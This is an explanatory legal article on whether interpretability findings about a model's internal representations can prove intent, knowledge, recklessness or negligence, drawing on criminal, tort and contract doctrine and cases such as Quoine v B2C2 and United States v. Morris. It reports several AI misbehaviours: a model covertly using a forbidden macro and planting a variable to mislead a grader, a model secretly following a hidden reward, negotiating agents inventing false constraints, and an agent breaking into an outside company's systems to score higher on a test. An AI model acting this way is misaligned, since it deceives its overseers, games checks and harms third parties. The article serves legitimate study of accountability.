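# Interpretability Findings About an AI Model's Goals as Evidence of Intent or Negligence

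## What interpretability finds and what the law asks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Researchers sometimes report a finding about a particular model or episode, such as that a model was representing the idea of a test when it acted. Courts and regulators regularly have to decide what somebody intended, knew or ought to have known. When the disputed conduct involved an AI system, a party may want to offer such a finding as evidence of intent, knowledge, negligence or a defective product.

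As of early December 2026, no court was known to have relied on an interpretability finding about a model's goals to prove intent or negligence, or to have refused to hear one. Such rulings may still exist, because trial judges settle many disputes over evidence in unpublished orders. The closest litigation concerns other kinds of evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys disputes over access to evidence about automated systems, and its example cases concern source code, training data, validation studies and user logs, not a model's internal states. The law on proving states of mind is old and settled, but how it applies to a model's internal states is still a matter of argument.

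### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model turns text into numbers, computes with them through a series of layers, and turns the result back into text. At each layer, for each word or piece of a word, the model computes a vector *h*, a long list of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. These intermediate numbers are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, and they are about as hard to read by eye.

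*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal signal, such as a direction in the space of activations, and the content is what the signal stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call both a "feature", which can cause confusion. Lawyers have a further reason to keep the two apart, because researchers measure the vehicle, while the content is their interpretation of it.

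The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one concept. The encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* describes it as a test of whether a linear classifier can decode a feature from a given layer. To build a probe for falsehood, a researcher runs a set of true and false statements through the model, records the activations *h*, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. The researcher can then report that the activations at a particular word resembled those the model produces on false statements, but not that the model knew it was lying. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied falsehood in the examples, and a model need not use information just because a classifier can extract it.

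Unlike with a probe, researchers using a sparse autoencoder don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of entries, called features, from a large dictionary, *h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where each *d* is a fixed direction and nearly all the weights *f* are zero for any one activation. Researchers, or another model, then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature named "ends in 91." The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the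 question, so a researcher can report that a feature that responds to numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran. This supports an innocent explanation of conduct that might otherwise look like concealment, namely that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in prose. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation *h*, and the second uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance between them, *‖h − ĥ‖²*. The reasoning is that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must have captured much of what was in it. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

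The plainest example is a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it." At the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the NLA produced a description about a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit." This result supports the statement "the description generated from the activation at the line break refers to a rabbit." However, the NLA's training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, and the same description wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the text.

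Probes, sparse autoencoders and NLAs only observe a model's activations, whereas in steering a researcher alters them and watches whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the rabbit description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, scaled the difference between them to a chosen strength, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time.

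Another of their trials is closer to what a court would care about. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 always gave one until the researchers added a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) showing a reward for even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model accordingly, and odd answers became more frequent than they did under steering in a random direction. Because the edit changed only the words about reward, the effect is hard to attribute to a crude push towards a particular answer. The researchers can therefore say that changing this representation changed what the model did. Williams and colleagues hold that internal structure explains something only once observed effects on behaviour have confirmed its role. If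 they are right, a finding that has not been tested by intervention or against behaviour is a hypothesis.

### Fault, defect and standards of proof

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind," is the mental state that a crime requires. American lawyers usually discuss it using the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Code has no legal force until a legislature enacts some version of it, as the New Hampshire General Court did in *General Requirements of Culpability*. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, judges that the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on fault.

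Those provisions, in section 2.02, set out four grades. A person acts purposely as to a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk." He acts negligently when he should be aware of such a risk, whether or not he is. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from proper conduct. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies any lower one.

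Suppose a manager releases an AI agent that then wipes a stranger's files. The manager acted purposely if the aim of the release was to wipe the files, and knowingly if the aim was something else but the manager knew the loss was practically certain. The manager acted recklessly if they had seen test results showing a serious risk and went ahead without justification, and negligently if they overlooked a risk that no reasonable person in their position would have missed.

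Under Section 2.02, a person also knows a fact if they are aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. Federal criminal law uses different terms. Under *Mental States*, a chapter of model jury instructions from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, a defendant acts "intentionally" by either desiring a result or knowing that it is practically certain. The term therefore covers two of the Code's grades.

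Civil negligence requires less than criminal negligence, the lowest grade of criminal fault. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and caused harm as a result. The shortfall need not be gross. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay distinguish negligence, where the defendant failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person should have noticed, from recklessness, where the defendant noticed the risk and chose to disregard it.

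A design defect claim does not depend on the maker's state of mind. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm. An interpretability finding might matter to such a claim simply as a description of how the product works. It is less certain whether a model counts as a product. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, but Gervais and Nay report that judges in recent AI cases increasingly consider that view incomplete.

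How sure the judge or jury must be depends on the kind of case. In an ordinary civil case, the claim must be more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts attach no official number to that standard. *McWane (N.D. Ala.) Court Jury Instructions (4.5.05)* (2005), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, defines a reasonable doubt as "a real doubt, based upon reason and common sense," and adds that the prosecution need not exclude all possible doubt. If all the evidence together made it 70 per cent likely that the manager knew of the danger, that would prove the point in a civil case but almost certainly not in a criminal one.

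### Inferring a state of mind

Courts have always applied these tests without direct access to anyone's mind. The Third Circuit's model jury instructions state that "one cannot read another person's mind," so jurors may consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, along with all the surrounding circumstances. They may also infer that a person intended the natural and probable consequences of acts the person knowingly did. Jurors are not required to draw this inference, and a judge would err by telling them to presume such intent.

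The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to civil cases in *Aikens* (1983). Louis Aikens, a Black employee of the Postal Service, alleged that it had refused to promote him because of his race. The trial court required direct proof of discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a plaintiff may prove a case by circumstantial evidence, "as in any lawsuit." Aikens had shown that over eight years his employer consistently promoted white colleagues ahead of him, and that most of them had far less education. A witness also testified that the person responsible for the promotions had made derogatory remarks about Black people. The justices quoted Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge who wrote in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion," though very difficult to prove.

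An interpretability finding would be one more piece of circumstantial evidence. A developer can record every number that a model computes, which nobody can do to a defendant, but those numbers still have to be interpreted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a model's true belief is unobservable. To check whether their NLA could detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, they varied how realistic the situation looked and confirmed that the NLA's readings rose and fell as expected, which is itself circumstantial proof. If the question is about a person's state of mind, what a model represented is only one of the facts surrounding that person's conduct, to be weighed with the emails and the test reports.

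Interpretability findings could be a valuable part of the evidence about a model's intent. Jurors commonly work out what a defendant knew by asking what any ordinary person would have known. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) argues that this method can't be relied on for algorithms, because an algorithm may lack any given item of common knowledge. A court would therefore need experts to explain the algorithm's own model of the world.

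### Three questions that are easily confused

Disputes about AI and intent tend to run together three separate questions:

1. What did the model represent?
2. What did the people who built or used it intend?
3. What did the company know, or what should it have known?

An episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows how widely the answers can differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and included a variable in its script indicating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The text that the model wrote mentioned neither a grader nor a trick.

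The finding is direct but fallible evidence of what the model represented. Whether the model also *intended* to deceive is a matter of philosophical dispute. O'Keefe et al. (2025), writing about AI agents that break the law, acknowledge that attributing mental states to AI systems is controversial. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes two camps: realists look for a mental state that the subject actually experiences, while interpretivists ascribe whatever state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour. Participants split evenly between the two views for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, and many doubted that AI systems have mental states. A court can often leave this dispute unresolved, because the law places its duties on persons and, as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*,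 AI agents are not persons.

The macro episode is poor evidence of what anybody at Anthropic intended, because training can produce a habit that no one asked for. *Operational Agency* (2026) nonetheless proposes to trace a system's goals back to the mental state of its developer or deployer, and gives the example of an AI whose reward function its makers explicitly designed to circumvent copyright protections. The example is persuasive because people wrote the reward function. Since nobody wrote the tendency that an NLA detects after training, a claimant would need other evidence to connect it to a human purpose, such as a training record or an instruction, as well as a rule for deciding whose purpose counts.

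The finding is more relevant to what the company knew. Anthropic's researchers came across the macro episode while auditing the model before its release, so they had some notice that it could behave this way. The weight of that notice would depend on how reliable the reading was, who saw it, and how closely any later harm resembled the episode. Gervais and Nay make a similar argument from an experiment that looked only at behaviour. In fifty trials, they told an AI agent to build a working web server and introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted files. The agent never replaced its objective with another. They conclude that people who deploy such agents can reasonably be taken to know how persistent the agents are, which strengthens the case for recklessness when someone releases one into a dangerous setting without safeguards. They do not conclude that the agent had a guilty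 mind. No court has adopted that reasoning in the cases they discuss, but it usefully separates the agent's state of mind from what its deployers knew. To show that a company planned to deceive, a prosecutor would need evidence about its people, not just about the model. Even if nobody at the company intended the deception, the company may have known that the model could deceive.

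## Deciding whose state of mind must be proved

The law treats human beings, companies and a few other bodies as legal persons, but not AI models, so a finding about a model does not by itself prove anyone's guilt. A claimant or prosecutor has to connect the model's internal state to a defendant, usually the developer, the deployer or the user who set the task. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes how that connection can fail for every party at once. The developer may lack the required mental state, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear a legal duty.

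The difficulty is greatest when a goal emerged in training and no one chose it. An experiment by Gervais and Nay suggests what such a case might look like. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in a hundred sessions, one instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. The agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Suppose a company deploys an agent like this as its buyer, a supplier cuts its price because of an invented ceiling, and researchers later find signs in the activations that the model represented the ceiling as false. Nobody at the company asked for the lie or knew about it. Legal scholars disagree about who should be held responsible for such harm, and the finding would be used differently under each of their accounts.

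### The personhood proposal

One proposal is to make the model a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. *Operational Agency* describes another version, in which the AI would carry insurance to compensate its victims and its makers would pay only for egregious conduct. If the supplier could sue the buying agent itself, the finding would be evidence of the defendant's own state of mind, and it would not matter that no human had chosen the goal.

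Critics reply that nobody can jail a model, that it may own nothing beyond what its makers gave it, and that the makers could use it to shield themselves from liability. Gervais and Nay add that the cost would fall on the developer or deployer anyway. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have existed for two thousand years, among them corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace." An AI agent may have no such human behind it, and making it a legal person would not supply one. *Law-Following AI* notes that even the law that protects animals works by imposing duties on humans. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against AI personhood, and American law currently treats a model as property.

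### Doing without the model's intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose an approach that would make the model's actual mental states irrelevant. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so a rule requiring intention could leave no one liable for harm done through AI. They would instead apply two techniques that courts already use. Courts can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what that person actually intended, as tort law does with a person who acts knowing that injury is practically certain. They can also measure conduct against an external standard, usually that of a reasonable person. For AI, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable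 care.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice," meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list someone's crimes and it makes some up. Ayres and Balkin see no sense in asking whether the chatbot acted with malice. They compare it to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The court would ask whether the designers chose the training material with care, tested the system, filtered its output and kept it up to date. Users, unlike the chatbot, do have intentions, and one who words a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure acts with actual malice.

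Under this approach, the court would presume that the buying agent meant to deceive if the deception was foreseeable, so the supplier would not need the finding to prove intent. The finding might still be relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care. If researchers could detect the false ceiling afterwards, the supplier could argue that the developer should have looked for such behavior before release. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the goal emerged by accident if a reasonable developer would have guarded against that kind of deception.

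This handles emergent goals well, but it can leave human defendants with less protection. Ayres and Balkin would apply a test of reasonableness even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a person. They argue that the stricter tests exist to protect human liberty, such as the freedom to speak without fear of being punished for an honest mistake, and that a program has no liberty to protect. But the defendant is still a person or a company run by people. Both of their worked examples, defamation and copyright, are civil matters, where a lower standard mostly puts the defendant's money at risk. In a criminal case, the same rule could take away a developer's liberty by convicting them of a crime that requires knowledge on proof only of carelessness.

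### Attributing the agent's conduct to its principal

Gervais and Nay keep the word "intent" but treat it as a tool for allocating responsibility. They point to *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had signed as a joke. The court considered how a reasonable person would have understood his words and conduct. American statutes on electronic contracts likewise bind a company to deals that its software makes without human review. On this view, a court should ask whether it has good reason to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. If it does, the principal, meaning the person or company the agent acts for, bears the consequences.

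They propose five factors to guide the decision:

- how far the system chose its own means without human control
- whether it kept to its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how opaque its workings are
- how much risk the setting involves

The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and Gervais and Nay regard this as an advantage. In the licence example, the company gave its agent a broad mandate and the agent deceived the supplier while carrying it out. The company would be liable for the misrepresentation, much as it would be if a human negotiator had made it. It could not avoid liability by showing that nobody expected the tactic, because a principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it.

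*Operational Agency* raises the doctrinal objection that legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and a model cannot consent. Gervais and Nay answer that the model is only the means of attribution. Nobody has to treat it as a party, because the conduct is the company's from the start.

That is enough to bind a company to a contract, but not to prove fraud. An employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's fraud because the employee knew the statement was false, and here no employee knew. The supplier might offer the finding to fill that gap. A court would then have to decide whether a model's representation of falsehood can stand in for an employee's knowledge, which the five factors do not settle. Under existing doctrines, this is the closest a finding about a model comes to proving a mental element directly.

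An interpretability finding could also help the defendant. Gervais and Nay argue that when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did, courts may require less proof or draw inferences against a defendant who controlled the system. They treat opacity as a lasting feature of these systems. But if interpretability gives a company a credible account of what its model was doing, the case for requiring less proof weakens.

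For crimes, Gervais and Nay look to what the people who released the agent knew, as they did with their web-server experiment. The finding about the ceiling might show that a risk existed, but prosecutors would have to prove separately that those people were aware of it.

### Inferring human fault from the design

*Operational Agency* looks for evidence of human fault in the system people built. It uses the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for human intent, its capacity to predict outcomes as a proxy for human foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. That evidence would come from reward functions, fine-tuning data, risk logs and filters. Building a system to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence about addictive content without showing that anyone wanted users to become addicted.

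The proxy for intent fails for the buying agent for the same reason it failed in the macro episode from Claude Mythos Preview's training. The company chose to reward low prices, but no person decided that the agent should lie.

The proxy for foresight is more promising. If a system's logs contained a warning that a tactic was likely to cause harm, *Operational Agency* would not let the developer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. An interpretability finding is a little like a log entry, but staff can read a log entry before the harm occurs, whereas nobody can learn anything from activations until someone applies a method to them. The article would also treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. Large models train on much of the public internet, so this would put every developer on notice of nearly every known danger, and the test would no longer separate careful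 developers from careless ones.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, starts from the fact that machine learning cannot begin until a person specifies what the system should optimise. Hilbert adds the selection of training data and feedback, the terms of deployment, the user's prompts, and the duty to watch for harm after release. Hilbert treats each as a layer of human intention, where responsibility depends on how specific the intention was and what the person knew or should have known.

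An analogy with dice explains the grading. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the possible results and their odds. If five identical throws in a row would cause damage, the maker of the ordinary die can foresee that this will occasionally happen, but a clear warning might shift responsibility to the player. Hilbert describes a language model as a die with astronomically many sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training. The developer chose the process that made a lie like the one about the ceiling more or less likely, though not the lie itself.

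Hilbert holds that an emergent goal weakens the chain of intention but never breaks it. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation, with its safety classifiers switched off, broke into an outside company's systems to score higher on a security test. On this view, the people who set that goal remain responsible for how the agent pursued it. The chain would break only if a system replaced its whole objective, leaving nothing traceable to human input. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, holds that no such system exists.

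The argument shows that there is nearly always somebody whose choices a court can examine, but it reveals much less about what that person intended. Every developer chooses an objective, whether they wanted a deceptive agent or worked hard to prevent one. Those developers differ in what they knew and what they did about it, and tracing the chain does not reveal that. An interpretability finding could help to show which link matters. If the agent lied as a means to the low price that its reward favoured, attention would turn to whoever set the reward. If it had picked up a general habit of deceiving, the selection of training data and the testing would matter more.

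Even when designers do not choose a system's goal, they decide how much memory, planning and access to tools it has, and so, as Chiappetta and Mahari point out, how far it can pursue any goal at all. Chiappetta and Mahari propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, averaging the five scores, and requiring closer oversight as the average rises. The test measures only behaviour, and they have not yet validated it. But their point about designers would help a claimant, because decisions about memory and tools leave records.

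### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Courts have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts. A leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case about trades between two computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and accidentally cut off its own pricing program from outside market data. Its existing orders gradually ran out. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then the best offers came from the software of B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed that software, had included a fallback price of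 10 bitcoin per ether to keep it running when it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Since no human on either side knew that the trades were happening, the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what point in time.

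Quoine wanted the judge to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trades. In 2019 the trial judge called this artificial and instead considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. Boonen knew that the software would post offers at the fallback price if the market emptied, but had not seen a real possibility that anyone would accept them. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and B2C2 won.

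*Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (Fountain Court Chambers, 2020) reports that, on appeal, a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. They reasoned that a deterministic program does what its programmer made it do, so a court can work backwards from the output to the programmer's mind. They also widened the inquiry. Boonen did not have to foresee this particular mistake. It would have been enough if he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had set out to exploit that. The relevant period also ran until the contract was made, so the test would also cover anyone who learned of the mistake before then and let the program run to profit from it. Boonen had done neither. The majority added that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about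 a term of the contract.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have made of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error. The programmer's earlier thoughts are not decisive under that test.

The majority's reasoning depends on the word "deterministic," which the Singapore Court of Appeal used to mean both that the same input always produces the same output and that the program cannot develop responses of its own. B2C2's software had both properties. A language model can have the first, if its operator removes the randomness from how it picks words, and still lack the second. Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody typed in the buying agent's invented ceiling, which traces back to a training process rather than a decision. The trial judge had expected the law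 to develop further for machines that could be said to have minds of their own.

The majority's two extensions apply to trained models better than its starting point does. A developer may know that its agents tend to invent constraints without foreseeing any particular lie. A developer who received the finding about false ceilings before the sale, but left the agent running to profit from them, would resemble the operator who discovers a mistake and says nothing. A finding made only after the sale could not show that kind of knowledge. This reasoning comes from one country's law of contractual mistake, so an American court could borrow it but would not have to follow it, especially not in a criminal case.

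### Blaming the machine's autonomy

In civil cases, California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, which would otherwise be a developer's obvious defence when nobody chose the AI's goal. The rule comes from AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026, and applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues a defendant who developed, modified or used it. The defendant can still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Gervais and Nay argue that without such a rule, each person involved can point to the system's autonomy, until nobody is responsible.

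AB 316 bars the company from arguing that the agent acted alone, but a supplier suing in California would still have to prove whatever its claim required, including knowledge of falsehood if it alleged fraud. How the company could use its own findings is a harder question. Suppose its researchers testify that the habit of inventing ceilings arose in training and showed up in none of their tests. The statute excludes this testimony as an argument that the agent acted alone, but allows it as evidence that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the lie. A judge would have to decide which argument the company was really making, and might have to tell the jury to consider the testimony only on foreseeability. Offering it would also be risky for the company, because the supplier could then ask what the tests had looked for.

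## Proving purpose, knowledge or recklessness

California's rule does not apply in criminal cases, where a prosecutor must prove the mental state that the offence requires. For serious crimes, that is usually purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An interpretability finding could help prove each one, though in different ways and often against different defendants.

| Grade of fault | Finding that could help | Likely defendant | What would still be missing |
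|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Steering shows that the harmful conduct depended on a goal matching one in the model's instructions or reward | The user who gave the instruction, or the developer who designed the reward | Proof that a person wanted the harm, and not only the goal that led to it |
| Knowledge | Readings taken before release show that the model takes the harmful course almost every time in certain conditions | A developer or deployer who had the results and expected those conditions | Proof that somebody understood the results and realised the harm was practically certain |
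| Recklessness | A reading taken before release shows that the model sometimes treats a safeguard as an obstacle to get round | A developer or deployer who went ahead anyway | Proof that the decision-maker was aware of a substantial risk, had no justification for taking it and departed grossly from proper conduct |

Researchers who examine a model after the harm may still help prove purpose, because they can show that the model was following a user's instruction and had not misread it. To prove knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor needs a finding that existed at the time and a person who had seen it.

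Purpose is hardest to prove against a company whose product other people misuse. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two such prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Three of its officers were convicted at trial. FedEx, according to its indictment, kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A finding that a chatbot recognises requests for help with fraud and answers them anyway would put its developer in roughly FedEx's position. To compare the developer to Backpage, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody had shaped the chatbot to serve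 fraudsters.

### Intentional access and reckless damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, is a good statute to test these ideas on, because it applies different grades of fault to different parts of the same offence. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person commits a crime by "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act also contains three offences of causing damage:

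- **Intentional damage:** knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage, with up to ten years in prison for a first offence that does serious harm, such as losses of $5,000
- **Reckless damage:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage, with up to five years for the same harms
- **Damage without further fault:** intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, with up to one year for a first offence

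The reckless damage offence requires the defendant to have intended the access, but recklessness is enough for the damage. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2007), for example, a student deliberately broke into a university system with a program that guessed Social Security numbers, and crashed the system in the process. An engineer who carelessly lets a program access the same system has not committed this offence, however bad the damage.

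The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An agent that only copies files leaves them intact, so a prosecutor might have to charge the offence of obtaining information instead, for which recklessness is never enough.

Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department guidance expects prosecutors to have evidence that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Suppose an agent's activations represented a server as somebody else's property just before it logged in. This would be good evidence of awareness if the agent were the defendant, but if the defendant is a company whose testers believed the agent was sealed off from the internet, it would prove nothing about what the testers knew.

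### The worm in *United States v. Morris*

The best-known case on unintended damage under the CFAA began in 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and meant the worm to go unnoticed. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris worried that other programmers would block it by setting their computers to answer "yes" falsely, so he made it copy itself every seventh time it got that answer. He badly underestimated how often the check would take place, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

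In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so the government did not have to prove that he intended the damage. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but today's offences of reckless damage and damage without further fault still require intent only for the access.

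Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, use the case to argue that AI companies could face liability. They point out that the worm spread without further direction from its creator. In their view, a company might be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it a route to the internet.

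The comparison works for damage but not for access. Morris gave the worm four ways to break in, including guessing passwords, and designed it to reach computers where he had no account. He misjudged how far it would spread, but he meant it to get in. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company they broke into in July 2026. The Second Circuit also said that Congress chose "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A company careless about containment could rely on that passage in its defence.

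Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a civil claim proceed over a remote software update that damaged a car's systems. The same difficulty arises there, because Porsche sent the update on purpose but did not intend the damage.

An interpretability finding would not remove this difficulty. If researchers found that an agent's activations represented the break-in before the agent acted, that representation would be like the source code of Morris's worm, which set out how the worm would get into other people's computers. But Morris's code was evidence of his own plan because he had written it himself.

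### The dispute over the 2026 intrusions

Since OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, the main legal dispute has been whether any human had the necessary intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the element that a prosecutor lacks, a guilty mind, which the law recognizes in an employee but not in a model. The difference matters because American courts have been able, since *New York Central* (1909), to convict a company of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and partly for the company's benefit.

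Several former Justice Department officials doubt that a charge would succeed. Leonard Bailey, who headed a cybersecurity unit there, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj said that even if an agent acted intentionally, this would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies." If Raj is right, a prosecutor with a perfect reading of the agent's intentions would still face the difficult task of attributing them to the company. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

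Other lawyers see more scope for holding developers liable. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, because after the second, third or fourth, developers know what their agents can do.

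Kajunju's argument is strong on recklessness. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), which Just Security discusses, Knoller kept walking two large dogs unmuzzled after repeated warnings and about thirty incidents, and they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that, for a second-degree murder conviction, she had to have known she was endangering life, but not that death was highly probable. Warnings do not guarantee a conviction, however. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over fires in its Pinto cars, arguing that executives had known of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted. A developer with a specific finding about a specific model would be closer to Knoller's position than one with only general news about AI agents.

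But a developer can know that an agent is able to break into outside systems without being practically certain that it will. Awareness of that risk is enough for recklessness, but under the CFAA recklessness counts only towards damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Kajunju's argument therefore doesn't establish intentional access unless the developer knew much more than that such break-ins had happened.

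Victims can sue under the CFAA only over a violation of it, so they must prove the same mental state, although on the lower civil standard of proof. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a victim might sue on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the Act bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so foreseeability alone seems unlikely to be enough. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that, at the end of July 2026, the head of Hugging Face said his company was not then taking legal action.

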